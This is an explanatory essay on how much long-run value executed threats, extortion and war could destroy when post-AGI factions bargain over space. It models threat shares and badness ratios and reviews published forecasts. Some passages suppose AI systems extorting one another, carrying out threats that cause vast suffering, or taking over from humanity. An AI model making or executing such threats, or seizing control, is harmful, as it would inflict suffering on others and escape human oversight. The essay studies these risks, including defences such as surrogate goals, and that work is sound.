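# How Much Long-Run Value Would Executed Threats and Conflict Destroy?

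## What are executed threats, and what is the compromise they endanger?

An executed threat is a threat that someone carries out. One party commits to making the world worse by another party's values unless it gets a concession. The target refuses, or the two misjudge each other, and the harm follows. Researchers who study the very long-run future worry that such threats could spoil a promising compromise, in which groups with different moral views bargain over how to divide the resources of space and many of them get most of what they want.

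### The setting

The scenario begins after the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including the research and engineering needed to settle other star systems. Power is then divided among several groups (nations, ideological movements, AI systems, perhaps in time civilizations from elsewhere) that want to use the same matter and energy for different things. They have a lot to divide, since a civilization starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, according to the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse.

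The important bargaining probably happens early. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that distance would make later coordination slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, is 110 million light-years across, so signals from its edge would take 55 million years to reach an assembly at its center, and the assembly's decisions would take just as long to get back. Checking whether a remote region had kept its side of a deal would be even harder. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could assign each other separate regions or agree on one mixed package for every probe to carry. MacAskill also envisions groups exchanging claims and contracts over unreached resources before widespread settlement.

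Lost value can be expressed as a fraction of achievable value, which is the value of the best feasible future according to a given moral view, set to 1. MacAskill takes "best feasible" to mean a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Two groups may assign the 1 to entirely different futures, so a claim that threats would destroy a tenth of achievable value is incomplete unless it specifies whose moral view it uses.

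### What the parties gain by compromising

The standard example comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views. They think a society like today's, but without its glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want, would achieve most possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds its common-sense utopia there, while the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards, and this could happen even if the utilitarians start out as a small minority.

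The deal works because the two groups value additional resources differently. The majority holds a *bounded view*, on which value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, so one galaxy is nearly as good as all of them. The utilitarians hold a *linear view*, on which value rises in proportion to resources, so giving up the Milky Way loses them only one 20-billionth of the total.

The galaxy deal depends on a view that puts a ceiling on the difference Earth's descendants make, low enough that they can get near it. MacAskill points out that if the ceiling instead applies to the value of the whole universe, whatever humanity does moves the total along only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is nearly a straight line. People who hold that kind of view would bargain much as linear utilitarians do.

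Two groups with linear views have less to offer each other, since each wants every galaxy. They can still gain if some hybrid use of resources serves both. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with both. But if each group has a very specific idea of the best use, a hybrid is unlikely to serve both better than dividing the resources. Linear preferences may also become more common as people grow rich, because great wealth satisfies their bounded wants and leaves the linear ones unsatisfied. Groups with different preferences about location, timing and risk would have further reasons to trade.

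"Gains from compromise" here means the extra value that a moral view gets when groups bargain, compared with each group using its own share alone. Some of the literature compares bargaining with conflict instead. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them. The two sides are equally strong and are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 to each. A deal that protects large animals and species diversity, but eliminates many of the insects the ecologists care least about, might be worth 60 to each side, a gain of 10 over fighting. The gain over a peaceful split would probably be smaller, since each side would spend its half on its most important concerns first and might already get more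 than 50.

### How a threat differs from a trade

The bargaining power that makes these deals possible can also be used to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things that have no value for him. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably regard the world as worse than it would have been without Alice.

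Alice has other options, such as threatening to destroy something Bob loves or to withhold something she could make for him with few resources. MacAskill finds these less worrying, because the same resources generally give her more leverage when used for a specific harm.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets out the structure of such a case as a short sequence of moves. The would-be extorter either leaves things as they are (the default) or makes a threat. The victim surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. With invented numbers for Alice and Bob, each on their own scale, the outcomes look like this:

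| Outcome | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | +10 | −10 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice carries out the threat | −1 | −50 |

Bob's payment has to be Alice's best outcome, or she would have no reason to threaten. Paying has to leave Bob worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat has to leave Alice worse off than backing down or never starting, so she would harm animals only because Bob minds. The last condition, which makes the situation extortion, is that an executed threat must leave Bob worse off than the default. In an ordinary negotiation each side can also threaten to walk away, but walking away only puts the other side back where it began. Bob would therefore like his trading partners to be able to make credible promises,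 but would much prefer that Alice could not make credible threats.

Advanced technology may enable both trade and threats. Superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove the lack of trust that blocks many trades today. But in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill writes that groups could also modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce what others regard as bad unless those others pay.

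The table can clearly distinguish threats from trades because it stipulates the default, but real parties often disagree about what the default is. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each could therefore see the other as the one making threats. Legal systems prohibit blackmail and many other threats, but MacAskill notes that none has so far drawn the line in a way that rules out every value-destroying threat.

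Unclaimed galaxies would make the problem worse because there is no settled custom about who may do what there. Suppose Alice was going to run cruel farms in a distant galaxy anyway, and she offers to stop if Bob pays her. That is a sale, and Bob may welcome it. If she plans the farms only to get paid for stopping, it is extortion. If the deal falls through, the same animals suffer in both cases, but only the second counts as an executed threat. Estimates of how often threats are carried out therefore depend partly on assumptions about what people would have done with their resources anyway.

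### Three kinds of loss

When Alice carries out her threat, she spends resources making something that Bob's values count as bad. The result is worse for him than an empty galaxy, so even a small share of resources spent this way can do disproportionate damage on views that give bad things a lot of weight.

Extortion takes value from Bob without any such harm. If he gives in, nobody mistreats an animal, but his resources go to projects that are worthless to him. This is a loss by his values and a gain by Alice's. As long as her projects are merely worthless to him, he can lose no more than everything he had, though that could still be most of the value at stake. Forethought raises the possibility that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out.

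In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann proposed a remedy for only one of these losses. A potential victim would adopt a new and otherwise meaningless aversion, for instance to platinum spheres of one exact diameter, in the hope that extorters would threaten to build spheres instead of threatening to kill. Carrying out the threat would then produce only a harmless metal sphere. But the victim would still surrender resources to prevent this, and Baumann explicitly says that his idea doesn't address that loss.

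War is a third way to destroy value. Fighting uses up resources and kills people, even when neither side wants to create what the other hates. Wasteful competition is a related danger. A March 2026 comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* lists war, threats and a race that burns through the resources of space as separate dangers of several powers expanding at once.

Published discussions often don't separate these losses, and their wording affects which ones they include. "Conflict" generally means a costly failure to agree, which covers both executed threats and open war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines conflict as costly when all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome to the one that occurs. An executed threat meets this definition because Alice and Bob would both prefer the default, but successful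 extortion does not, because Alice prefers it to the default. A forecast of conflict in this sense would therefore leave out everything that victims give up by complying with threats.

A forecast about "threats" has the opposite defect, because it leaves out war and tends to combine the losses from giving in with the losses from refusing. In its summary, Forethought warns that unless someone prevents threats, the future could easily lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. The first outcome could occur because victims give in or because extorters carry out their threats. The second requires executed threats, at least where the extorters' own projects are neutral by the victim's values. Little public work separates the losses from giving in from those caused by executed threats. Forethought attributes this partly to researchers' reluctance to share their findings, because learning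 about the subject can make threats more likely.

To assess compromise on any moral view, we then need to estimate what fraction of achievable value executed threats, extortion and war would destroy in expectation, and whether that fraction exceeds what compromise adds. Let A be the value the view would reach if every group peacefully used its own share alone, G the gains from compromise, and L the three losses together, all measured on a scale where the best feasible future is 1. The expected value of the future on that view is A + G − L. If L is larger than G, the view's holders would have done better had the groups left one another alone. L includes wars that would have broken out without any bargaining, because A assumes peace. G can never exceed 1 − A, but L can exceed 1 if threats fill enough of space with things that are worse than nothing.

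## How does a small share of resources spent on threats become a large loss of value?

When a threat is executed, the loss includes both the good that the resources could have produced, by the victim's values, and the bad they produce instead. If the bad is many times larger than the forgone good, a civilization could devote nearly all its resources to excellent ends and still create a future no better than extinction.

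### The basic calculation

The best feasible future still has a value of 1, and human extinction has a value of 0, as Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate. The threat share, f, is the fraction of all resources that people spend on carrying out threats. The badness ratio, k, is the disvalue that a unit of resources can create, divided by the value the same unit could create. If everyone puts the remaining resources to the best possible use, the value of the future is

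V = (1 − f) − f·k

Here (1 − f) is the good from the remaining resources, and f·k is the bad from the threats. The loss, compared with a future without threats, is f(1 + k). V reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + k).

In a footnote, Forethought gives an example in which executed threats use 1% of all resources and each produces the worst thing possible. If bads weigh the same as goods (k = 1), as they do for classical utilitarians, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bads weigh 100 times as much (k = 100), the other 99% of resources adds 0.99 and the threats subtract 1.00, so the future is slightly worse than extinction.

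| Badness ratio (k) | Loss when f = 1% | Threat share at which V = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 10.01 | 0.1% |

In the footnote's second case, the future is almost exactly on the line between good and bad. If the threat share were 0.5% instead of 1%, V would be about 0.5.

David Althaus applies the same logic to the future as a whole in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He compares the weight a person gives to reducing bads, relative to increasing goods, with the ratio of good to bad that the person expects. By that person's values, the future is worth having if the expected ratio of good to bad is larger than the relative weight. In Forethought's example, there are 99 units of good for each unit of bad, just short of the 100 needed to offset it.

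The formula holds only if all resources not spent on threats go to the best possible use. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at only 5–10% of what it could be. If peaceful use of resources achieved a tenth of the possible value, there would be less good to offset the same harm from threats, and V would reach zero at a threat share of about 9% when k is 1 and about 0.1% when k is 100.

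### Breaking down the threat share

Nobody can observe f for a civilization that doesn't exist yet, but we can build it from smaller quantities. Suppose groups make n threats, each threat has a probability p of being carried out, and carrying one out uses a share r of all resources. The expected threat share is then

f = n·p·r

If there are 100 threats, each with a 2% chance of being executed and each using 0.1% of all resources if it is, then on average two are executed and f is 0.2%. V is then 0.996 if k is 1, about 0.80 if k is 100, and about −1.0 if k is 1,000. A V of −1.0 means that the future is as much worse than extinction as the best feasible future is better than extinction.

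These inputs are invented, and p is particularly hard to judge because well-informed parties have strong reasons to settle before anyone carries out a threat. A tenfold error in any one input changes f tenfold.

Multiplying averages can also mislead if groups carry out large and small threats at different rates. Suppose half of the 100 threats would each use 0.02% of resources and the other half 0.18%, which keeps the average at 0.1%. If groups carry out 3.9% of the small threats and 0.1% of the large ones, the average probability is still 2%, but f is only about 0.05%. If the two probabilities are swapped, f is about 0.35%. An estimate of p based mostly on minor disputes could therefore be far too high or far too low for the threats that matter most.

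The share of resources a threat requires probably also depends on the badness ratio, k. Suppose Alice demands a tenth of achievable value from Bob. Her threat has to be worse for him than giving in, so the share of resources she commits, r, multiplied by k must be more than 0.1. If k is 1, she needs a tenth of all resources. If k is 100, she needs only 0.1%, and if k is 1,000, only 0.01%. In each case, carrying out the threat destroys about a tenth of achievable value for Bob. As long as extorters threaten no more harm than their demands require, a higher k means that threats take fewer resources to carry out, but it doesn't make each one much more destructive.

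The figure of −1.0 for k = 1,000 assumes that r stays at 0.1%. Each of the 100 threats would then do as much harm as the best feasible future does good, which is far more than Alice needs to extract a tenth of that value. She might still threaten that much harm if Bob doubted that she would carry out the threat. If threats took few resources, more groups might also make them, which would raise n.

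### Why views on the badness ratio range so widely

People disagree about k partly because it combines a factual question with a moral one. The factual question is how much suffering, or whatever else a view counts as bad, a given amount of matter and energy could produce, compared with the best goods it could produce. The moral question is how much each unit of the bad should count.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that hardware designed for the purpose could produce as much pain per joule as pleasure, which gives k = 1 if pain and pleasure also have equal moral weight. Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is, so the comparison may be meaningless, like asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. He adds that Shulman leaves out the resources needed to create the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

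Surveys give some evidence about the moral weight. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world that contains both extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme suffering, like being tortured. One group imagined that some people are always happy and the rest always suffer. The other imagined that everyone divides their time between the two states in the same proportion. On average, both groups wanted about 75% of the people, or of the time, to be happy, a three-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering, before they would call the world better than no world.

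The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so in a second experiment the researchers gave them a symmetrical scale from −100 to +100. The average answer ranged from 62% happy people, when happiness was extreme and suffering mild, to 82%, when happiness was mild and suffering extreme. When both were extreme, it was 72%, or about 2.6 happy people for each suffering person.

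Other questions produce far larger numbers. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person similarly intense pleasure. The lowest number of minutes of pleasure that anyone would accept was 800. But people may be more reluctant to cause pain than to approve of a world that contains it, and only their approval of the world matters for the value of an outcome. The survey figures are therefore better evidence about k, although ordinary people's judgments about human lives may be poor evidence about suffering engineered to be as bad as possible.

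Philosophical arguments cover an even wider range. MacAskill's draft work on moral uncertainty gives bads about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If the factual ratio is one to one, a 1% threat share would then reduce total value by 5 to 11 percentage points. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) sets out an argument from intuitively plausible principles that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth. If so, k has no upper limit for threats that involve such suffering, and the well-being produced with the remaining resources could not make up for any threat share above zero.

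Averaging across moral views doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how we put the views on a common scale. MacAskill gives an example with three views and a one-third credence in each. If extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on every view, the worst feasible future has a value of −1 on two views and −10,000 on the third, so its average value is about −3,300. If we instead make the distance from the worst future to the best the same on every view, the worst future is on average only about twice as bad as the best one is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both methods implausible, since each makes the moral stakes depend on how large the reachable universe is.

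Even for one person, k may vary with the kind of suffering. In an example from Althaus, Anna would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing. An extorter who knew this would threaten torture. A single k also cannot fit every threat when the victims have different values. Defacing a shrine may be among the worst things to the people who worship there, while a utilitarian might regret only the wasted resources. If a tenth of the resources spent on threats went to things a given view counts as worst (k = 100) and the rest to things it counts as neutral, the average k would be 10. On that view, the loss from a 1% threat share would then be 0.11, instead of the 1.01 it would be if k were 100 for every threat.

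### What changes when value has a ceiling

The formula for V treats value as proportional to resources, so it suits linear views. On a bounded view, the result depends on whether we sum goods and bads *jointly*, by subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the ceiling to the net total, or *separately*, by applying a separate curve to each and then combining the results.

A simple example shows the difference between summing goods and bads jointly and summing them separately. Suppose x units of good have a value of x/(x + 1), so that one unit gets halfway to the ceiling and each further unit adds less. Suppose also that bads subtract value along the same curve. One world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a second has 5 units of good and no bad. If goods and bads are summed jointly, the first world has a net 9 units and a value of 0.90, which is higher than the second world's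 0.83. If they are summed separately, the first world gets 0.91 for its goods and loses 0.50 for its single unit of bad, leaving 0.41, which is lower than the second world's 0.83.

Separate summing is so sensitive to threats because the first bads count at full strength, even when more goods would add little value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilization that settles all 10²² star systems within reach and devotes one part in 10²², or one star system, to bad things. If a utopia around one star achieves at least half the maximum possible value, and the limit on negative value is equally large, that one system of bads subtracts at least half the maximum. The future then falls short of half its achievable value. The same share of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. A threat share of 0.2% would be 20 billion billion star systems.

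Forethought applies these distinctions to a future in which executed threats use a "small but meaningful fraction" of resources. It asks whether that future would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one.

| Moral view | If bads don't weigh much more than goods | If bads weigh much more than goods |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, summed jointly | Likely mostly great | Unlikely to be mostly great |
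| Bounded above, summed separately | Unlikely; worth zero at most | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded above | Uncertain; unlikely if other groups' uses of resources have little value on this view | Unlikely to be mostly great |

Only one of these verdicts is clearly favorable, and it applies to a type of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider implausible. On a jointly summed view with a low ceiling, a future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them is worth the same as extinction. Adding one utopia around one star would make that future mostly great, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that so small a change could matter so much.

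The same feature makes the damage from threats abrupt. If k is 100 and the threat share is 0.2%, goods still exceed bads by an enormous margin, so a jointly summed view loses almost nothing, while a linear view would lose a fifth of achievable value. If the threat share rises above 0.99%, the net total becomes negative and all the value disappears. The conclusion that heavily weighted bads make a mostly great future unlikely therefore depends on the threat share exceeding that threshold.

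The favorable verdict also requires goods to outnumber bads, which may not happen under a compromise that gives one side very little. In the galaxy deal, the common-sense majority takes the Milky Way and leaves about 20 billion other galaxies to the utilitarians. A threat share of 0.2% would be 40 million galaxies. If the majority counts the utilitarians' galaxies as neutral and the threatened harms as bad, it has one galaxy of goods against 40 million of bads, and its joint total is far below zero. The deal can still work if the majority also values much of what the utilitarians build. Otherwise, the majority would need a share of space larger than f·k to come out ahead, even though one galaxy seemed enough to satisfy it.

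Summing goods and bads separately has its own problem if there is a floor on how bad things can get. Once a world is close to the floor, further bads hardly count, so someone with this view would accept a vast amount of new suffering for a small new good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is plainly wrong. They conclude that the least implausible bounded views sum goods and bads separately and have no meaningful floor, and on those views executed threats do the most damage.

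MacAskill has since proposed, in *The Saturation View* (2026), that a life or experience adds less value the more similar ones already exist. This view doesn't fit neatly into the table. If bad experiences saturate in the same way, a galaxy full of identical victims would be much less bad than the formula implies, and an extorter would have to vary the victims to threaten as much harm.

### What an average can hide

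An expected loss is a poor guide to the typical loss when several uncertain quantities multiply together. Baumann discusses this problem in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). The product of many independent factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. The tail's importance depends on a spread parameter, σ.

The harm from executed threats, n·p·r·k, is a product of this kind. If each of the four inputs is independently uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, at one standard deviation, the product has a σ of 2. Its average is then more than seven times its median, so multiplying four median guesses would underestimate the expected harm about sevenfold. The worst 1% of cases account for about 37% of the expected harm. The true tail would be somewhat shorter, since neither p nor f can exceed 1.

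Baumann thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialize, and sees only moderate support for focusing on the worst cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that a long tail doesn't necessarily mean that one or even a few sources account for most expected suffering. So a skewed distribution is a reason to estimate the tail of executed threats carefully, but it doesn't show that threats are the main danger.

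Even if we knew every input exactly, we could not tell from the average whether threats are likely to be executed together. In the earlier example with k = 100, there are 100 threats, each with a 2% chance of execution, and V falls below zero if ten or more are executed. If the threats are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 30,000. But they might share a cause, such as a single breakdown in the system that enforces agreements, so that either all of them are executed or none are. There is then a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance that threats consume a tenth of all resources and V falls to about −9. The expected value is about 0.80 in both cases.

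A person with a linear view would be indifferent between the two situations. For a person who sums goods and bads separately, with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, one executed threat of this size cancels nearly all the good. With independent threats, there is an 87% chance that at least one goes ahead, so the expected value is about 0.13. With a shared cause it is 0.98, assuming that the future contains almost no bads from other sources. If it already contains many, value on this view is close to the floor before anyone makes a threat, so executed threats can lower it only slightly.

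## What estimates have been published?

No one appears to have published a figure for the threat share, f, or for how much achievable value executed threats would destroy. A few writers have made assumptions about threats or ranked them against other dangers. Many more have estimated the probability of related events, such as human extinction or a war made worse by AI, and some of those figures loosely limit the range of reasonable estimates.

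### Assumptions and rankings

Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest to giving a number when they assume that executed threats take up a "small but meaningful fraction" of resources. Forethought doesn't estimate how likely that is, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't looked into threats in much depth, although they think the subject is important.

The phrase could refer to shares that differ by about 20 orders of magnitude, depending on the moral view. On the views most sensitive to threats, even one star system out of 10²² is meaningful, while a share far below 1% would hardly matter to a classical utilitarian.

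Moorhouse and MacAskill also move between a probability and an amount. They warn that even small *risks* of executed threats can reduce the expected value of a world with bargaining, and then that most value could be lost if a small *fraction of resources* goes to threats. An estimate of f needs both the probability and the amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent executed threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, because most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to them. That advice depends on how much damage an executed threat would do, and it would be less compelling if executed threats were extremely rare.

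The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. It calls an s-risk "agential" when agents would cause the suffering deliberately. Its researchers believe that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation. They give particular weight to conflict between powerful AI systems, because extortion and executed threats against altruistic values could lead directly to enormous suffering.

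We can't convert this ranking into lost value without knowing how much suffering to expect in total. Suppose threats account for half of all expected suffering. If the total would cancel 0.2% of achievable value, threats would cancel 0.1%, and if the total would cancel 60%, threats would cancel 30%. The ranking would be the same in both cases. The agential category is also broader than threats, since agents could cause suffering out of hatred or as punishment without demanding anything.

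Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, suggests only that the probability of s-risks may not be negligible. He later considered large-scale threats very unlikely to materialize. That could be consistent with the Center on Long-Term Risk's ranking, because an unlikely event can still dominate an expected total if it is bad enough. Without numbers, we can't tell whether he and the Center disagree.

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing as much good as possible, answered a question about s-risks by saying they knew of no estimates, or at least no public ones. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a map of ways the future could go badly. When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned even rough probabilities to the scenarios, Gloor replied that nobody had done so in any principled way.

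Gloor thinks very good futures are a lot more likely than very bad ones, because a civilization would deliberately try to create a very good future, while a very bad one requires things to go wrong in specific ways. He thinks it is reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely. His argument about the extremes is weaker for threats than for accidents, since an extorter picks a harm because someone hates it. But extorters would rather get what they demand than carry out the harm, so an executed threat still requires something to go wrong.

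Another of Gloor's figures implies a rough ratio of good to bad. He calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, in practice, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He puts the boundary at views that weigh extreme suffering very roughly 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times to be conservative. Someone exactly on the boundary would be torn between creating happiness and preventing suffering, which implies that the happiness people could hope to create is about 100 times the suffering they could hope to prevent, before any moral weighting.

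That ratio includes suffering from every cause and leaves out whatever people can't influence, and Gloor urges a lot of caution about such numbers. If we nevertheless treat it as a forecast of the whole future, and assume that a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness, then suffering would take up about 1% of resources, and threats could take up no more than that. For someone with a badness ratio (k) of 1, the loss from threats could be at most 2% of achievable value, which would settle the question. For someone with a k of 100, the loss could be anywhere from zero to all achievable value, so the estimate wouldn't narrow the range at all.

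### Forecasts of takeover, extinction and war

Forecasts of AI takeover are much more common than forecasts of threats, but they are a poor substitute. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, the philosopher Vinding considers it unclear whether the outlook for s-risks is better or worse if humans keep control of the future than if they lose it to AI. Success in aligning AI with human values could create opportunities for extortion. For a hostile AI to extort an aligned one, someone must build the aligned AI, and the hostile AI must appear before the aligned one controls everything and must prefer extortion to its other options. If a single misaligned AI takes over first, there may be nobody left on Earth to extort.

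*Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a page from AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, lists figures that 15 people published up to 2023. None of the figures concerns threats. They range from James Fodor's 0.05% chance that unaligned AI permanently dominates humanity to Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty that advanced AI would kill everyone.

The page also lists scenarios from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who has since revised his numbers. He gave a 7% probability to a future in which AI is broadly aligned with human values but people still create an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds, and 0.2% to human extinction through accidental or intentional nuclear war. The 7% could include executed threats against digital minds, but it could also include the mistreatment of digital workers by people who aren't trying to extort anyone.

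Threats could also occur in a scenario that Wildeford counts as a success, in which aligned AI decisively ends the current period of high risk. He gave this scenario a 10% probability. Many groups might survive in it and bargain over space, so a forecaster who lists only the ways humanity could lose control will miss threats between groups that keep control.

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate on the same page is the product of six conditional probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that AI systems capable of advanced planning become feasible by 2070 and ending with a 95% chance that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Nate Soares used the same six steps and got 77%. Building a figure for threats in the same way, by estimating f from n, p and r, would make disagreements easier to locate but wouldn't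 necessarily make them smaller.

Only one person on the page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, estimated a loss of expected value. According to AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of a 2019 interview, Christiano thought that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. Christiano also argued that few things can each reduce the future's expected value by 10%, since otherwise no value would be left. We should therefore start out doubting that any particular danger, including threats, would reduce it that much.

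Readers of Rohin Shah's summary objected that losses can multiply instead of adding up. If each danger removes 10% of whatever value remains, ten of them leave 35% of the original value, and it takes 44 to leave less than 1%. MacAskill believes that the future, given survival, is worth only 5–10% of what it could be. Even that estimate is consistent with between 22 and 28 losses of that size.

Executed threats pose a more basic problem for Christiano's argument, because their losses can exceed 100%. His argument is a better guide to successful extortion, where losses usually have a limit. To cause a 10% loss, executed threats would need to take up 5% of all resources if k is 1, but only about 0.1% if k is 100.

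Survey researchers have given war more attention. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of several possible causes (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). One was a war between humans that would not have led to catastrophe without advances in AI. Among the 75 respondents, the median probability for war was between 10% and 12.5%, about the same as for each of the other four named scenarios. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

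The respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Maxime Riche, a reader, tried to derive research priorities from the results and concluded that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the answers could support this, partly because the scenarios overlapped and better cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Threats overlap with these scenarios too. If one breakdown in trust could lead to extortion, war and careless AI development, adding up separate estimates for each would count some losses more than once.

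More recent surveys have focused on survival. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on dangers to humanity's long-term future, gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Multiplying that median by the 2020 figures for war would suggest a probability of about 3%, but the two groups answered different questions more than five years apart. Some attendees also noted that disempowerment wouldn't necessarily make the future bad, so the 25% doesn't measure lost value.

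The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median forecast is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and 1% and 2% if progress is slow. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median by 2100 is 15% if progress is rapid.

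Deaths on Earth in this century are a poor measure of lost long-run value. Someone could carry out a threat in a distant galaxy, against victims created for the purpose, without killing anyone now alive. A war could also kill a tenth of humanity without greatly changing the long-run future. Gloor guesses there is an 80–90% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space, although he says this is among the subjects he knows least about. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. Neither figure covers how the AI would use the rest of the universe, or whether it would have rivals to threaten.

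| Source | What the figure or ranking describes | Result | Are threats separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Share of resources spent on executed threats | "Small but meaningful" (assumed) | Yes |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Deliberately caused suffering, compared with other s-risks | Among the largest in expectation | No, includes other motives |
| Baumann | Probability of s-risks | May not be negligible | No |
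| Gloor | Weight on suffering at which preventing it takes priority | About 100, perhaps 1,000 | No |
| Wildeford, in AI Impacts | Existential catastrophe through abuse of animals or digital minds, by 2100 | 7% | No |
| Christiano, in Rohin Shah's summary | Expected value lost through failure to align AI | About 10% | No |
| Clarke and colleagues | War between humans, given an existential catastrophe from AI | Median of 10–12.5% | No |
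| Summit attendees, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median of 10% (rapid progress) or 2% (slow) | No |

### Why numbers are rare

Forethought notes that some researchers keep their work private for fear of encouraging threats. Estimates may be especially sensitive, because a careful one would have to specify which harms a group minds most and how likely it is to give in to avoid them, and both would be useful to an extorter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's ranking may also depend on unpublished reasoning. The forum member who knew of no public estimates warned that the Center's posts may not fully explain why it worries so much about AI conflict, and that readers might need to talk to its researchers.

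This secrecy makes the published record hard to interpret. A researcher who privately concluded that threats were a serious danger would have more reason to keep quiet than one who found them trivial, so the absence of high estimates is only weak evidence that the danger is low. But people who study threats full time probably chose the subject because it worried them, so their rankings may be too pessimistic.

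Researchers who publish estimates have no past cases to count. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that there is little empirical evidence about any AI catastrophe, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Several people on the AI Impacts page described their own figures as quick estimates or said that they changed from day to day. Threats over the resources of space are even further from anything that has happened, since the groups that would make them don't exist and nobody has built the technology that would make their commitments binding. Lohn recommends that analysts use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside probabilities. For threats, for instance, an analyst could work out how large f would have to be to change a decision, without claiming to know its actual size.

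Anyone who estimates a loss must also decide whose values to use and what to count. People want different things, so nearly everyone would find even a peaceful future worse than their ideal. A writer who attributes that whole shortfall to failed cooperation will report a much larger loss than one who counts only executed threats, even if both expect the same events.

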